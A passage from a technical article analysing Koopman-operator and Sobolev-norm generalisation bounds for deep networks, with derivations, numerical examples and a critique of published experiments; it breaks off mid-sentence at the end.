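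The bounds that multiply layer norms do this, and so do bounds based on compression, which become smaller when the weight matrices have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A low-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to describe, so a network made of such matrices belongs to a smaller class. Training tends to lower the rank, but *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) states that, as far as is known, no generally accepted theory explains how low rank relates to generalisation.

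Goldblum and colleagues tested the connection directly. They trained image classifiers in the usual way and then changed the rank of the weight matrices during a few further passes through the data (15 for the ResNets, 8 for the fully connected network). To lower the rank, they set the smallest singular values of each layer to zero, retrained and repeated. To raise it, they cut the largest singular values down to a constant, which makes the values more equal. Their measure was the effective rank, the sum of the singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

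| Network and dataset | Unmodified | Rank raised | Rank lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.66 | 93.66 | 94.44 |
| ResNet-18 without skip connections, CIFAR-10 | 92.95 | 91.71 | 92.42 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 73.08 | 72.67 | 72.57 |
| ResNet-18 without skip connections, CIFAR-100 | 72.13 | 71.35 | 71.28 |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 58.79 | 58.19 | 58.06 |

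No change of rank moved the accuracy by more than 1.3 points, and the high-rank version beat the low-rank one in three of the five comparisons. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that rank plays little or no role in practical image classification. They changed the rank only after the network had learned the task, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect earlier in training. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) later found that a bias towards low rank is associated with slightly better performance but is not crucial for it. A bound that is small only for low-rank matrices doesn't cover many networks that generalise well. Hashimoto and colleagues looked for a bound that can be small when the matrices have full rank.

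### A network as a product of Koopman operators

Suppose layer $j$ has $d_j$ neurons and the input has $d_0$ coordinates. Each layer below the last computes $T_j=\sigma_j\circ b_j\circ W_j$, and the whole network is

$$f = g\circ b_L\circ W_L\circ T_{L-1}\circ\cdots\circ T_1,$$

where $W_j$ is a weight matrix, $b_j$ adds a bias vector, $\sigma_j$ is the activation function and $g$ turns the last layer into a single number. The maps on the right act first.

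The Koopman operator of a map $\varphi$ takes a function $h$ to $K_\varphi h = h\circ\varphi$. Bernard Koopman introduced these operators in 1931 to study dynamical systems. They are linear even when $\varphi$ is not, because $(u+v)\circ\varphi = u\circ\varphi+v\circ\varphi$. They also work backwards: if $\varphi$ maps layer 1 to layer 2, then $K_\varphi$ takes functions on layer 2 to functions on layer 1. The network is therefore

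$$f = K_{T_1}\cdots K_{T_{L-1}}\,K_{W_L}K_{b_L}\,g,\qquad\text{with}\quad K_{T_j}=K_{W_j}K_{b_j}K_{\sigma_j}.$$

We start with $g$, a function on the last layer, and compose it with one layer at a time until we have a function of the input.

Hashimoto and colleagues give each layer its own Sobolev space, of order $s_j > d_j/2$ on $\mathbb R^{d_j}$. The norm $\|K\|$ of an operator is the largest factor by which it can multiply a function's norm. The norm of $f$ in the input layer's space is therefore at most the norm of $g$ times the norms of all the operators. Since the input layer's space is an RKHS, the ball bound $RB/\sqrt n$ applies with this product as $R$. The proof uses the kernel only at the input layer and uses the later layers' spaces to track the norm.

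### The norm of an invertible layer

Suppose all layers have the same width $d$, all spaces have the same order $s$, and $W$ is invertible. We need to know how much larger the norm of $h\circ W$ can be than the norm of $h$.

Substituting $y=Wx$ in the Fourier integral of $h\circ W$ gives

$$\widehat{h\circ W}(\omega) = \int h(Wx)\,e^{-ix\cdot\omega}\,dx = \frac{1}{|\det W|}\,\hat h\big((W^*)^{-1}\omega\big),$$

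where $W^*$ is the transpose of $W$. The determinant appears because $W$ multiplies volumes by $|\det W|$. Now put this into the Sobolev norm and substitute $\omega = W^*\xi$, which contributes a factor $|\det W|$ from the volume element:

$$\|h\circ W\|_s^2 = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^d}\int\frac{|\hat h((W^*)^{-1}\omega)|^2}{|\det W|^2}(1+|\omega|^2)^s\,d\omega = \frac{1}{|\det W|}\cdot\frac{1}{(2\pi)^d}\int|\hat h(\xi)|^2(1+|W^*\xi|^2)^s\,d\xi.$$

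One of the two determinants in the denominator has cancelled. The integral differs from $\|h\|_s^2$ only in its weight, which has $|W^*\xi|^2$ in place of $|\xi|^2$. Since $|W^*\xi|\le\|W\||\xi|$, the new weight is at most $\max(1,\|W\|^{2s})$ times the old one. Taking square roots,

$$\|K_W\| \le \frac{\max(1,\|W\|^s)}{|\det W|^{1/2}}.$$

The numerator and denominator reflect two effects of squeezing a function. In one dimension with $s=1$, the squared norm is $\int h^2+\int (h')^2$. Replacing $h(x)$ by $h(4x)$ makes the function four times as steep but confines it to a quarter of the width. The first integral falls to a quarter, and the second rises by a factor of $16/4=4$. The squared norm therefore at most quadruples, so the norm at most doubles, which matches the formula's $4/\sqrt4=2$.

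Biases cost nothing. Shifting a function multiplies its Fourier transform by a complex number of absolute value 1, which leaves the norm unchanged.

### The full bound

Multiplying the operator norms and applying the ball bound gives the first theorem of Hashimoto and colleagues, for the class of networks with a fixed $g$:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F) \le \frac{B\,\|g\|_s}{\sqrt n}\;\sup_{W_1,\dots,W_L}\prod_{j=1}^{L}\frac{\max(1,\|W_j\|^s)}{|\det W_j|^{1/2}}\;\prod_{j=1}^{L-1}\|K_{\sigma_j}\|.$$

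Here $B^2 = k(x,x)$, where $k$ is the Sobolev kernel on the input space, and this value is the same for every $x$. The supremum is over the weight matrices in the class. If the class contains all matrices with spectral norm at most $C$ and determinant at least $D$ in absolute value, each layer contributes at most $\max(1,C^s)/\sqrt D$.

The function $g$ must belong to the last Sobolev space, so it has to vanish at infinity. A Gaussian $e^{-\|x\|^2}$ vanishes at infinity, but the softmax function that most classifiers use does not. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest replacing such a $g$ with a function that agrees with it on a region containing all of the last layer's outputs. The replacement must be square-integrable, so if the original $g$ does not decay, the replacement's norm $\|\cdot\|_s$ grows with the volume of the region.

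The argument bounds the complexity of the networks by that of the whole ball containing them, which also includes many functions that no network of this shape computes. The resulting bound is the one for a kernel method with the same radius. Since $|f(x)|\le\|f\|B$, the bound is at least the largest value of $|f|$ divided by $\sqrt n$.

### Which activations qualify

The factor $\|K_\sigma\|$ must be finite. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that it is if $\sigma$ meets two conditions:

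- $\sigma$ is $s$ times differentiable and all these derivatives are bounded;
- $\sigma$ is invertible, and both $\sigma$ and its inverse are Lipschitz, meaning that neither can stretch distances by more than a constant factor.

The first condition is needed because the norm of $h\circ\sigma$ involves derivatives up to order $s$, which by the chain rule contain derivatives of $\sigma$ up to the same order. A layer with 784 neurons therefore needs an activation with at least 393 bounded derivatives. The second condition allows the change of variables $y=\sigma(x)$ in the integrals. If $\sigma$ squeezes a large region into a small one, then $h\circ\sigma$ can be large over a huge volume even if $h$ is large only over a small one, and the square of $h\circ\sigma$ may not have a finite integral.

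The ReLU fails both conditions. Tanh and the sigmoid are smooth enough, but their inverses are not Lipschitz. A smoothed Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, satisfies both. The proof covers whole-number orders, and a standard interpolation argument extends it to the orders between them.

The size of the factor is harder to pin down. For order 1 and an increasing activation that acts on each neuron separately, the change of variables gives

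$$\|K_\sigma\|\le \frac{\max(1,\sup\sigma')}{(\inf\sigma')^{d/2}},$$

so the limit grows exponentially with width if the smallest slope is below 1. At order 1 the space is an RKHS only when $d=1$, and higher orders add more terms from the chain rule. Hashimoto and colleagues leave a tight estimate to future work. They point out that the factor doesn't depend on the weights, so it plays no part in a comparison of different weights in the same architecture. It does matter for whether the bound is vacuous.

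### Why large weights need not raise the bound

Let $W=c\,I$, a multiple of the identity with $c\ge1$. Its spectral norm is $c$ and its determinant is $c^d$, so the layer contributes

$$\frac{c^s}{c^{d/2}} = c^{\,s-d/2}=c^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the excess smoothness. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $c=1000$, that is a factor of 1.41 in every dimension. The Frobenius norm of the same matrix, which the bound of Golowich and colleagues uses, is $1000\sqrt d$.

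This follows from the scaling that the first section used for narrow bumps. Squeezing a function makes it steeper but reduces its volume. At order $d/2$ these effects cancel exactly, so the norm's growth depends only on how far the order exceeds $d/2$.

But the same scaling makes narrow spikes cheap when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and in the bound this shows up in $B$. The integral for the kernel's value at zero distance works out to

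$$B^2 = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{(4\pi)^{d/2}\,\Gamma(d/2+\alpha)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For small $\alpha$, $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is about $1/\alpha$, so $B$ grows like $1/\sqrt\alpha$. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the order and $B$.

If $\|g\|_s$ and the activation factors change little over the relevant range of orders, the best compromise for $L$ layers that each scale by $c$ minimises $\alpha^{-1/2}c^{\alpha L}$. The minimum is $\sqrt{2eL\log c}$, at $\alpha = 1/(2L\log c)$. One layer with $c=1000$ gives $\alpha\approx0.07$ and a factor of about 6. Ten such layers give a factor of about 19, while the product of their spectral norms is $10^{30}$. So for weights of this special form, the bound grows only as the square root of the logarithm of that product.

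For a general matrix, the shape matters more than the size. Let $\eta_1\ge\dots\ge\eta_d$ be the singular values of $W$, and suppose $\eta_1\ge1$. The determinant is their product, up to sign, so

$$\frac{\|W\|^s}{|\det W|^{1/2}} = \eta_1^{\alpha}\prod_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{\eta_i}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The first factor depends on the size of the matrix, and the rest depends on how unequal its singular values are. The product is 1 at any width if all the singular values are equal, as for an orthogonal matrix, and goes to infinity as one of them approaches zero. By contrast, for a given $\eta_1$, the Frobenius norm $\sqrt{\sum_i\eta_i^2}$ is smallest when the other singular values are close to zero. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore present their bound as a complement to the older ones.

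This also limits how well the bound can explain the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues. Full rank only requires that no singular value is zero, but the Sobolev factor has one term for every singular value and can grow exponentially with width when many of them are well below the largest. Reducing the largest singular values lowers their ratios to the small ones, even if the small ones do not increase. The ResNets in the experiments also used the ReLU, which fails both conditions on the activation, so the theorem does not apply to them as it stands.

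### When the weights are small

Small weights are a problem for this bound. Hashimoto and colleagues often summarise the layer factor as $\|W\|^s/|\det W|^{1/2}$, but the numerator in the theorem is $\max(1,\|W\|^s)$, which is larger when $\|W\|<1$. For $W=\tfrac12 I$ the shorter formula gives $2^{-\alpha}$ and the correct one gives $2^{d/2}$. Halving the weights makes $h\circ W$ flatter, which ought to make it simpler, but its Sobolev norm can still go up, because the norm includes the integral of the squared function and the function is now spread over $2^d$ times the volume.

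A norm that counts only derivatives avoids this. Mohammadigohari, Borsani and Di Fatta (2026), in *Operator-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Multitask Deep Learning*, work out one such case, the RKHS of the Brownian kernel on an interval $[-r,r]$. It contains functions with $f(0)=0$, and its squared norm is $\int (f')^2$. Composing with multiplication by $w$, where $|w|\le1$, changes the norm by a factor of at most $|w|^{1/2}$, and an activation contributes at most the square root of its largest slope. For a single output,

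$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)\le\|g\|\sqrt{\frac rn}\;\prod_{j=1}^{L}|w_j|^{1/2}\;\prod_{j=1}^{L-1}\big(\sup|\sigma_j'|\big)^{1/2},$$

with the largest product over the class on the right. The exponent $\tfrac12$ is the excess smoothness of one derivative in one dimension, and smaller weights now lower the bound. But the result covers only networks with one neuron per layer and no biases, in which every map keeps the interval and its midpoint in place. Mohammadigohari and colleagues do not present it as an improvement on the Sobolev bound, since the two concern different classes of functions.

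### Layers that widen

Most networks change width from layer to layer. Suppose the weight matrix $W$ maps $\mathbb R^{d_{l-1}}$ injectively into a higher-dimensional space $\mathbb R^{d_l}$. The range of $W$ is a $d_{l-1}$-dimensional subspace of $\mathbb R^{d_l}$, and $h\circ W$ depends only on the values of $h$ on that subspace.

The operator $K_W$ therefore works in two steps. Write $W=QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the range and $R$ is a square invertible matrix. Then $h\circ W=(h\circ Q)\circ R$. The function $h\circ Q$ is the restriction of $h$ to the range, in ordinary coordinates, and the result for invertible matrices applies to $R$. Since $W^*W=R^*R$, we have $|\det R|=\det(W^*W)^{1/2}$, so the second step contributes

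$$\frac{\max(1,\|W\|^{s_{l-1}})}{\det(W^*W)^{1/4}}.$$

For example, the matrix with the single column $(3,4)$ maps the line into the plane and stretches it by 5. Here $W^*W=25$, and with $s_{l-1}=1$ the factor is $5/25^{1/4}=\sqrt5\approx2.2$.

The first step contributes a restriction constant $G_l$, which limits how large the norm of the restricted function can be compared with the norm of $h$. The full bound for a network whose layers never narrow is

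$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)\le\frac{B\,\|g\|_{s_L}}{\sqrt n}\;\sup_{W_1,\dots,W_L}\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{G_l\,\max(1,\|W_l\|^{s_{l-1}})}{\det(W_l^*W_l)^{1/4}}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\|K_{\sigma_l}\|.$$

The definition of $G_l$ turned out to need care. Hashimoto and colleagues defined it as the ratio of the two norms for one particular function, the one that the layers above $W_l$ compute. They expected it to be small. They showed that it is when this function behaves like a Gaussian, and for functions that vanish near the origin they bounded the average of its square over all orientations of the range. But a Rademacher bound has to hold for a whole class of functions at once, and each function in the class has its own ratio. Mohammadigohari and colleagues point out that a ratio for one function cannot stand in for a constant that covers the class. They define $G_l$ as the largest possible ratio over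 all functions in the space and all matrices in the class, and they impose a condition that keeps it finite:

$$s_{l-1}\le s_l-\frac{d_l-d_{l-1}}2.$$

A short calculation shows where this comes from. Let $q=d_l-d_{l-1}$, and split each frequency into a part $\omega_1$ along the range and a part $\omega_2$ perpendicular to it. Setting the perpendicular coordinates of $x$ to zero in the inverse Fourier transform amounts to integrating over $\omega_2$. The restricted function therefore has the Fourier transform $(2\pi)^{-q}\int\hat h(\omega_1,\omega_2)\,d\omega_2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

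$$\Big|\int\hat h\,d\omega_2\Big|^2\le\int|\hat h|^2(1+|\omega|^2)^{s_l}\,d\omega_2\;\cdot\int\frac{d\omega_2}{(1+|\omega_1|^2+|\omega_2|^2)^{s_l}}.$$

The last integral is proportional to $(1+|\omega_1|^2)^{q/2-s_l}$. The restriction is therefore sure to have a finite Sobolev norm of order $s_l-q/2$, and in general of no higher order. Each dimension lost costs half a derivative. The calculation also gives the constant exactly, for every $s_{l-1}$ that the condition allows:

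$$G_l^2=\frac{\Gamma(s_l-q/2)}{(4\pi)^{q/2}\,\Gamma(s_l)}.$$

The condition can be rewritten as $s_{l-1}-d_{l-1}/2\le s_l-d_l/2$, so the excess smoothness must not fall from one layer to the next. Requiring every order to exceed $d_l/2$ does not guarantee this. For a layer that widens from two neurons to four, orders of 1.5 and 2.25 exceed their minimums of 1 and 2, but the condition allows at most 1.25 for the first. A remark in the appendix of Hashimoto and colleagues wrongly presents a slightly stronger inequality as a consequence of injectivity. Mohammadigohari and colleagues do not call the earlier theorem mistaken, and it is easy to repair, since using the same $\alpha$ on every layer satisfies the condition with equality. The orders in the earlier paper's experiments, $s_l=(d_l+0.1)/2$, already satisfy it this way.

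When $\alpha$ is the same in every layer, the product $B\,G_1\cdots G_L$ equals the value of $B$ for the Sobolev kernel on the last layer. For example, in a step from the line to the plane with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, $B^2$ is 0.5 and $G^2$ is 0.318, and their product, 0.159, is the value of $B^2$ for order 1.5 on the plane. A widening network thus has the same bound as one of constant width, with both $B$ and $\|g\|$ measured at the last layer. The constants $G_l$ are all below 1 when the layers widen, but this does not really improve the bound, because the product of $B$ and $\|g\|$ at the last layer is never less than the largest value of $|g|$.

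### Several outputs

A classifier usually has one output per class. *On the Koopman-Based Generalization Bounds for Multi-Task Deep Learning* (Nicosia and Pardalos, 2025) extended the Koopman approach to several outputs and several tasks. The later theorems of Mohammadigohari and colleagues cover both invertible and injective weight matrices.

For networks with $m$ outputs, the Sobolev kernel is multiplied by an $m\times m$ matrix $M$ that describes how the outputs are related. The complexity uses a separate random sign for each output of each example. In the bound, $B$ becomes $B\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}M}$, where the trace $\operatorname{Tr}M$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the norm of $g$ is weighted by $M^{-1}$. The layer factors don't change. If $M$ is the identity, the squared norm of $g$ is the sum of the squared norms of its components, and the extra factor is $\sqrt m$, or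 about 3.2 for ten classes. Going from the outputs to a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the output vector introduces a further factor of $\sqrt2$.

### Koopman factors below, weight norms above

Injectivity rules out any layer that narrows, and almost every classifier has one. The network that Hashimoto and colleagues trained on MNIST has layers of 784, 1024, 2048, 2048 and 10 neurons, so its last weight matrix cannot be injective. They therefore apply the Koopman argument to the first $l$ layers and the older peeling argument to the rest.

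As in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, each peeled layer costs a factor $2\|W_j\|_F$. After $L-l$ steps only the lower layers remain, and their Koopman norms bound what is left. Apart from the constants, the restriction factors and the activation factors, the result is

$$\frac{2^{L-l}}{\sqrt n}\;\prod_{j=l+1}^{L}\|W_j\|_F\;\prod_{j=1}^{l}\frac{\max(1,\|W_j\|^{s_{j-1}})}{\det(W_j^*W_j)^{1/4}}.$$

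The upper layers can be narrow and have singular weight matrices, because peeling requires neither smoothness nor injectivity. The split also suits many networks, which tend to widen near the input and narrow towards the output. Hashimoto and colleagues interpret the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues as showing that ranks are higher near the input and lower near the output. The Koopman factor works better for well-conditioned matrices, and the Frobenius norm works better for matrices with a few dominant singular values.

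Changing methods in the middle of a network adds a dependence on width to the bound. After peeling, the lower part of the network has one output for each neuron in layer $l$, and each output is a separate function with its own Sobolev norm. Hashimoto and colleagues work through a network with one hidden layer of Gaussian units. When they add up the contributions of the hidden neurons, the bound grows linearly with the width. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to each neuron and then taking the length of the resulting vector improves this to the square root of the width. The peeled bound for a layer with orthogonal weights contains the same square root, because the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix is the square root of the width. The combined bound therefore includes a width-dependent factor from the change of method and another from each upper layer whose singular values are all of similar size.

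Hashimoto and colleagues also prove a version without peeling, which bounds the complexity of the network by the Koopman factors of the lower layers times a sum of two terms. The first term is the complexity of the upper layers alone, and the second measures how far a function that the upper layers can compute is from a combination of kernel functions with random plus and minus signs. Flipping all the signs negates this combination, so no fixed function can be close to it for most choices of signs. When the layers have equal widths and orders, the second term is therefore about as large as the bound obtained directly from the upper layers' Sobolev norm. This version separates the roles of the lower and upper layers, but it rarely gives a smaller bound than the plain Koopman one.

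## What the Sobolev bound gives for orthogonal, random and trained weights

A square weight matrix $W$ contributes the factor $\max(1,\|W\|^s)/|\det W|^{1/2}$ to the Sobolev bound and its Frobenius norm to the bound of Golowich and colleagues. The table compares the two for 3-by-3 matrices with $s=1.55$, which is an excess smoothness of 0.05, the value Hashimoto and colleagues used in their experiments. The matrix $\operatorname{diag}(a,b,c)$ has $a$, $b$ and $c$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

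| Weight matrix | Sobolev factor | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| Any orthogonal matrix | 1 | 1.73 |
| $2I$ | 1.04 | 3.46 |
| $\operatorname{diag}(2,\,1,\,0.5)$ | 2.93 | 2.29 |
| $\operatorname{diag}(1,\,1,\,0.01)$ | 10 | 1.41 |
| $0.5\,I$ | 2.83 | 0.87 |

The matrix $\operatorname{diag}(1,1,0.01)$ shrinks the third coordinate by a factor of 100. Composing a function with it stretches the function by the same factor in that direction, so the integral of its square is 100 times larger and its norm can be 10 times larger. Judged by its Frobenius norm, the same matrix is slightly simpler than the identity.

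For $0.5\,I$, the short formula without the maximum gives 0.97 instead of 2.83. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the factors are never below 1, which is true only with the maximum. An extra layer can then never make the bound smaller, and the factor is exactly 1 only for orthogonal matrices. Hashimoto and colleagues also write in their introduction that large singular values make the bound small, but the row for $2I$ shows that this holds only if the largest singular value stays fixed.

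For a single layer, these factors cannot be reduced if the bound must hold for the whole Sobolev space. Each factor is the exact norm of the layer's Koopman operator, because the layer multiplies the norms of some functions in the space by amounts arbitrarily close to it. But the norm of the function that a network actually uses may grow far less. For example, in three dimensions, composing $g(x)=e^{-\|x\|^2}$ with $0.5\,I$ multiplies its norm in a Sobolev space of order 2 by only 1.12, while the bound allows a factor of 2.83.

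### Random matrices and the condition number

Hashimoto and colleagues describe their bound as tight when the condition number is small. In high dimensions, however, the condition number is a poor guide to the factor's size, because the factor depends on every singular value. A 100-by-100 matrix with half its singular values equal to 1 and half equal to 0.5 has a condition number of only 2 and a Frobenius norm of 7.9, but its factor is $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, singular values that are on average 1% below the largest give a factor of about 50.

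Random matrices do much worse. Let $W$ be a $d$-by-$d$ matrix whose entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. As $d$ grows, its largest singular value approaches 2, a standard result in random matrix theory. To estimate the determinant, build up the volume spanned by the columns one column at a time. The part of column $k$ that is perpendicular to the earlier columns has $d-k+1$ free coordinates, each with variance $1/d$. Its squared length is therefore $(d-k+1)/d$ on average, and multiplying over the columns gives

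$$\mathbb E\big[(\det W)^2\big]=\prod_{k=1}^{d}\frac{d-k+1}{d}=\frac{d!}{d^d}\approx e^{-d},$$

where the last step keeps only the exponential part. A typical $|\det W|^{1/2}$ is therefore about $e^{-d/4}$. Since $s$ is close to $d/2$, the numerator is about $2^{d/2}=e^{0.347d}$, and the factor grows roughly as

$$e^{(0.347+0.25)\,d}\approx e^{0.6d}.$$

At $d=100$ this is about $10^{26}$, to within a factor of ten. Changing the scale of the entries makes almost no difference. For example, Kaiming initialisation, a common way to choose the starting weights, doubles the variance, which multiplies the factor by only $2^{\alpha/2}$, where $\alpha$ is the excess smoothness.

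The Frobenius norm of this matrix is about 10, the same as for an orthogonal matrix of that size. If every other factor in both bounds is 1, a weight factor of $F$ requires $400F^2$ examples to bring twice the complexity down to 0.1.

| 100-by-100 matrix | Sobolev factor | Examples needed | Frobenius norm | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 1 | 400 | 10 | 40,000 |
| Random normal | about $10^{26}$ | about $10^{54}$ | about 10 | about 40,000 |

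The advantage for orthogonal matrices grows with depth. Ten orthogonal layers have a Sobolev factor of 1, but the product of their Frobenius norms is $10^{10}$, so a bound based on that product requires about $4\times10^{22}$ examples. Most networks, however, start from random matrices, and in the tangent-kernel regime the weights hardly move during training. A wide network of this kind with square hidden layers can generalise well even though its Sobolev bound is extremely large.

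Random weight matrices are better conditioned in layers that widen. If $W$ maps 100 inputs to $m$ neurons and has random normal entries of variance $1/m$, the same calculation with $\det(W^*W)^{1/4}$ in the denominator gives a factor of about $10^{15}$ for $m=200$ and three million for $m=1{,}000$. The factor is still about 130 for $m=10{,}000$, when the layer is a hundred times as wide as its input.

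### The factors that do not depend on the weights

The sample sizes above are optimistic for orthogonal matrices because the other factors are not really 1. The product $B\|g\|$ is still fairly small. For $g(x)=e^{-\|x\|^2}$ in 100 dimensions, the best Sobolev order is about $d/2+0.65$, which gives $B\|g\|\approx3$. With a single orthogonal layer and no activation, the complexity is therefore at most $3/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples and a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, this limits the gap to about 0.10 with 95% confidence. The guarantee is far from vacuous, but it covers a tiny class. Because the Gaussian is rotationally symmetric, a rotation followed by a shift just moves its centre, so the class contains only translates of one function.

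The activation factor $\|K_\sigma\|$ is a much bigger problem. Hashimoto and colleagues used a smoothed Leaky ReLU whose slope approaches $\tfrac12$ for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. Consider functions that are nonzero only far out in the region where every neuron's input is very negative. There the activation is almost exactly multiplication by $\tfrac12$, so composing with it has the same effect as the matrix $0.5\,I$, which can raise the norm by $2^{d/2}$. The Sobolev norm does not depend on where a function sits, so we can move these functions as far out as we like and make the approximation as good as we like. Hence

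$$\|K_\sigma\|\ge 2^{d/2}$$

at every order.

Rescaling the activation does not help, because it leaves the ratio of the two slopes unchanged, and that ratio makes the activation behave like a badly conditioned matrix wherever some neurons are active and others are not. For example, doubling the activation gives slopes of 1 and 2. Where one neuron's input is very positive and all the others are very negative, the activation then acts like $\operatorname{diag}(2,1,\dots,1)$, whose factor is $2^{s-1/2}$, which is still more than $2^{(d-1)/2}$.

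For a layer of 1,024 neurons, $2^{d/2}$ is about $10^{154}$. Nothing else in the theorem can cancel it, since the weight factors are at least 1 and the product of $B$, the restriction constants and $\|g\|$ is at least the largest value of $|g|$. With this activation, the bound therefore grows exponentially with width and is vacuous for any network of ordinary size, whatever its weights. Hashimoto and colleagues describe their bound as completely independent of the width for orthogonal weights, but here that is true only of the weight factor.

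A very small network can avoid this. The first experiment below uses a network with layers of 3, 3 and 6 neurons, including the input layer. Suppose that the columns of both weight matrices are perpendicular unit vectors, and take an excess smoothness of $\tfrac12$ on every layer. Then the product of $B$, the restriction constants and $\|g\|$ is 1.52 for the Gaussian $g$ above, and the complexity is at most $1.52\,\|K_\sigma\|/\sqrt n$. Squared error between numbers in $[0,1]$ is 2-Lipschitz, so with 1,000 examples the gap is at most $0.19\,\|K_\sigma\|+0.13$. Since $\|K_\sigma\|$ is at least 2.8, this bound is at least 0.67. It is below 1 only if $\|K_\sigma\|$ is below about 4.5, and checking that would require a tight estimate of the activation factor.

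The layer factors multiply, so the bound also grows with depth. Other ways to control the Sobolev norm of a deep network can grow even faster. Bouhsine (2026), in *Action at a Distance*, studied networks whose units square an inner product and divide it by a squared distance plus a constant. If the weights stay within fixed limits, every such network lies in one Sobolev RKHS. The proof limits the derivatives of each layer in terms of those of the layer before. If $M_\ell$ is the limit on the norm at layer $\ell$, this leads to a recurrence of the form

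$$1+M_\ell\le C(1+M_{\ell-1})^q,\qquad q>1,$$

so the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth. With $C=1$, $q=2$ and $M_0=1$, the limit is about $4\times10^9$ after five layers and $10^{308}$ after ten. Bouhsine calls the result qualitative and the norm bound not useful for a deep stack. The remark applies to that class of networks and that method of proof. The Koopman product grows only exponentially, because composition with a fixed layer is a linear operation on functions.

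### The experiments of Hashimoto and colleagues

The idea that Koopman bounds explain why networks with high-rank weights generalise has spread to other kinds of network. *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks* (2026), for example, states it in a study of networks trained to satisfy differential equations. Hashimoto and colleagues tested this idea in three sets of experiments, one on synthetic data and two on images.

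The synthetic task was to learn the function $e^{-\|2x-1\|^2}$ on $\mathbb R^3$ from 1,000 normally distributed points, using the network with layers of 3, 3 and 6 neurons. Over five runs, Hashimoto and colleagues plotted the generalisation gap during training against

$$\prod_{j=1}^{2}\frac{\|W_j\|^{s_j}}{\det(W_j^*W_j)^{1/4}},\qquad s_j=\frac{d_j+0.1}{2}.$$

The two fell together. The network satisfies the conditions of the theorem, so this is the most direct test of the three. But the plotted quantity leaves out $B$, $\|g\|$, the restriction constants and the activation factor, so its value can't show whether the bound is vacuous. It also uses the order of the space above each matrix, whereas the theorem uses the order of the space below. For the second matrix, this makes the exponent 3.05 instead of 1.55. If that matrix has three singular values equal to 2, the plotted factor is about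 2.9 and the theorem's is 1.04, so much of the change in the plotted quantity could come from the norm alone.

The training procedure also favoured agreement. The loss included the penalty

$$0.01\Big(\prod_{j}\det(W_j^*W_j)^{-1/2}+10\prod_j\|W_j\|\Big),$$

which pushes the plotted quantity down directly. Two quantities can also fall together over a training run simply because both depend on training time. A stronger test would compare finished networks that differ in architecture, data or training method, and check whether those with smaller bounds have smaller gaps.

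The second experiment used 1,000 MNIST training images, few enough to make generalisation difficult. Hashimoto and colleagues trained the fully connected network from the previous section, which has four weight matrices, with and without a penalty that they describe as $\|W_j\|+1/\det(I+W_j^*W_j)$. They ran each version three times. Without the penalty, test accuracy and the condition numbers of the first, second and fourth weight matrices stopped improving. With it, accuracy was higher, the condition numbers of the first two matrices fell and that of the fourth rose. The third matrix behaved erratically, and they do not plot it.

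They interpret this to mean that the lower layers rotate the signal into a convenient position, and the upper layers keep the important part and discard the rest. To check this, they measured the angle between the output of the second layer and those singular vectors of the third matrix whose singular values exceed 0.1. With the penalty, the output became more aligned with these vectors as accuracy rose, while without it the alignment stayed low.

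The penalty clearly worked as a regulariser, but the determinant can hardly be the reason. The first weight matrix has 784 singular values. If they are all near 1, $\det(I+W^*W)$ is about $2^{784}\approx10^{236}$, and its reciprocal is far too small to affect training. An appendix indicates that the image experiments used the norm of $I+W^*W$ instead of its determinant to avoid numerical overflow, in which case the penalty depends only on the largest singular value. Either way, the experiment tests a limit on the spectral norm, which the older product-of-norms bounds also justify. Training with the norm term alone would show whether the determinant adds anything.

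The third set of experiments used AlexNet and all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with the smoothed Leaky ReLU in place of the ReLU. Hashimoto and colleagues tracked the condition numbers of the convolutional layers from the second onwards, because the first weight matrix was too large for the computation. As test accuracy rose during training, the condition number fell in layer 2 and rose in layers 3 and 4. They conclude that their bound describes layer 2, while the Frobenius bound describes layers 3 and 4.

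This is only weak support for using different bounds for different layers. A falling condition number need not mean a small Sobolev factor, as the 100-by-100 example with condition number 2 shows. Also, if one bound improves when the condition number falls and the other improves when it rises, one of them will match any trend. The test would be stricter if the theory predicted in advance which trend each layer should show.

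They also trained AlexNet with a penalty on the first two layers. Test accuracy was about the same with and without it. The test loss grew as training continued without the penalty and grew much less with it, so the penalty reduced the gap in loss but not the number of mistakes. This penalty was

$$0.1\,\|W_j\|+\frac{0.001}{\|0.01I+W_j^*W_j\|},$$

and the norm in the denominator equals $0.01+\|W_j\|^2$. The whole expression is therefore a function of the largest singular value, and it is smallest when that value is about 0.25. There the theorem's factor is at its least favourable, because the maximum with 1 applies. For a square matrix with $d$ rows and spectral norm 0.25, the factor is at least $2^d$. So the penalty that reduced the growth in test loss would drive the proven bound up, not down.

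None of these experiments gives a value of the bound for a practical network, and the activation factor alone would make such a value vacuous. The image experiments are evidence that limiting the spectral norm of the lower layers can help, and that condition numbers change differently in different layers.

### A second study with proxies

In August 2026, Mohammadigohari and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with different measures. On the synthetic task they trained the same small network from five orthogonal starting points for 1,600 epochs (passes through the data), with a small penalty on the squared weights. They then compared two quantities,

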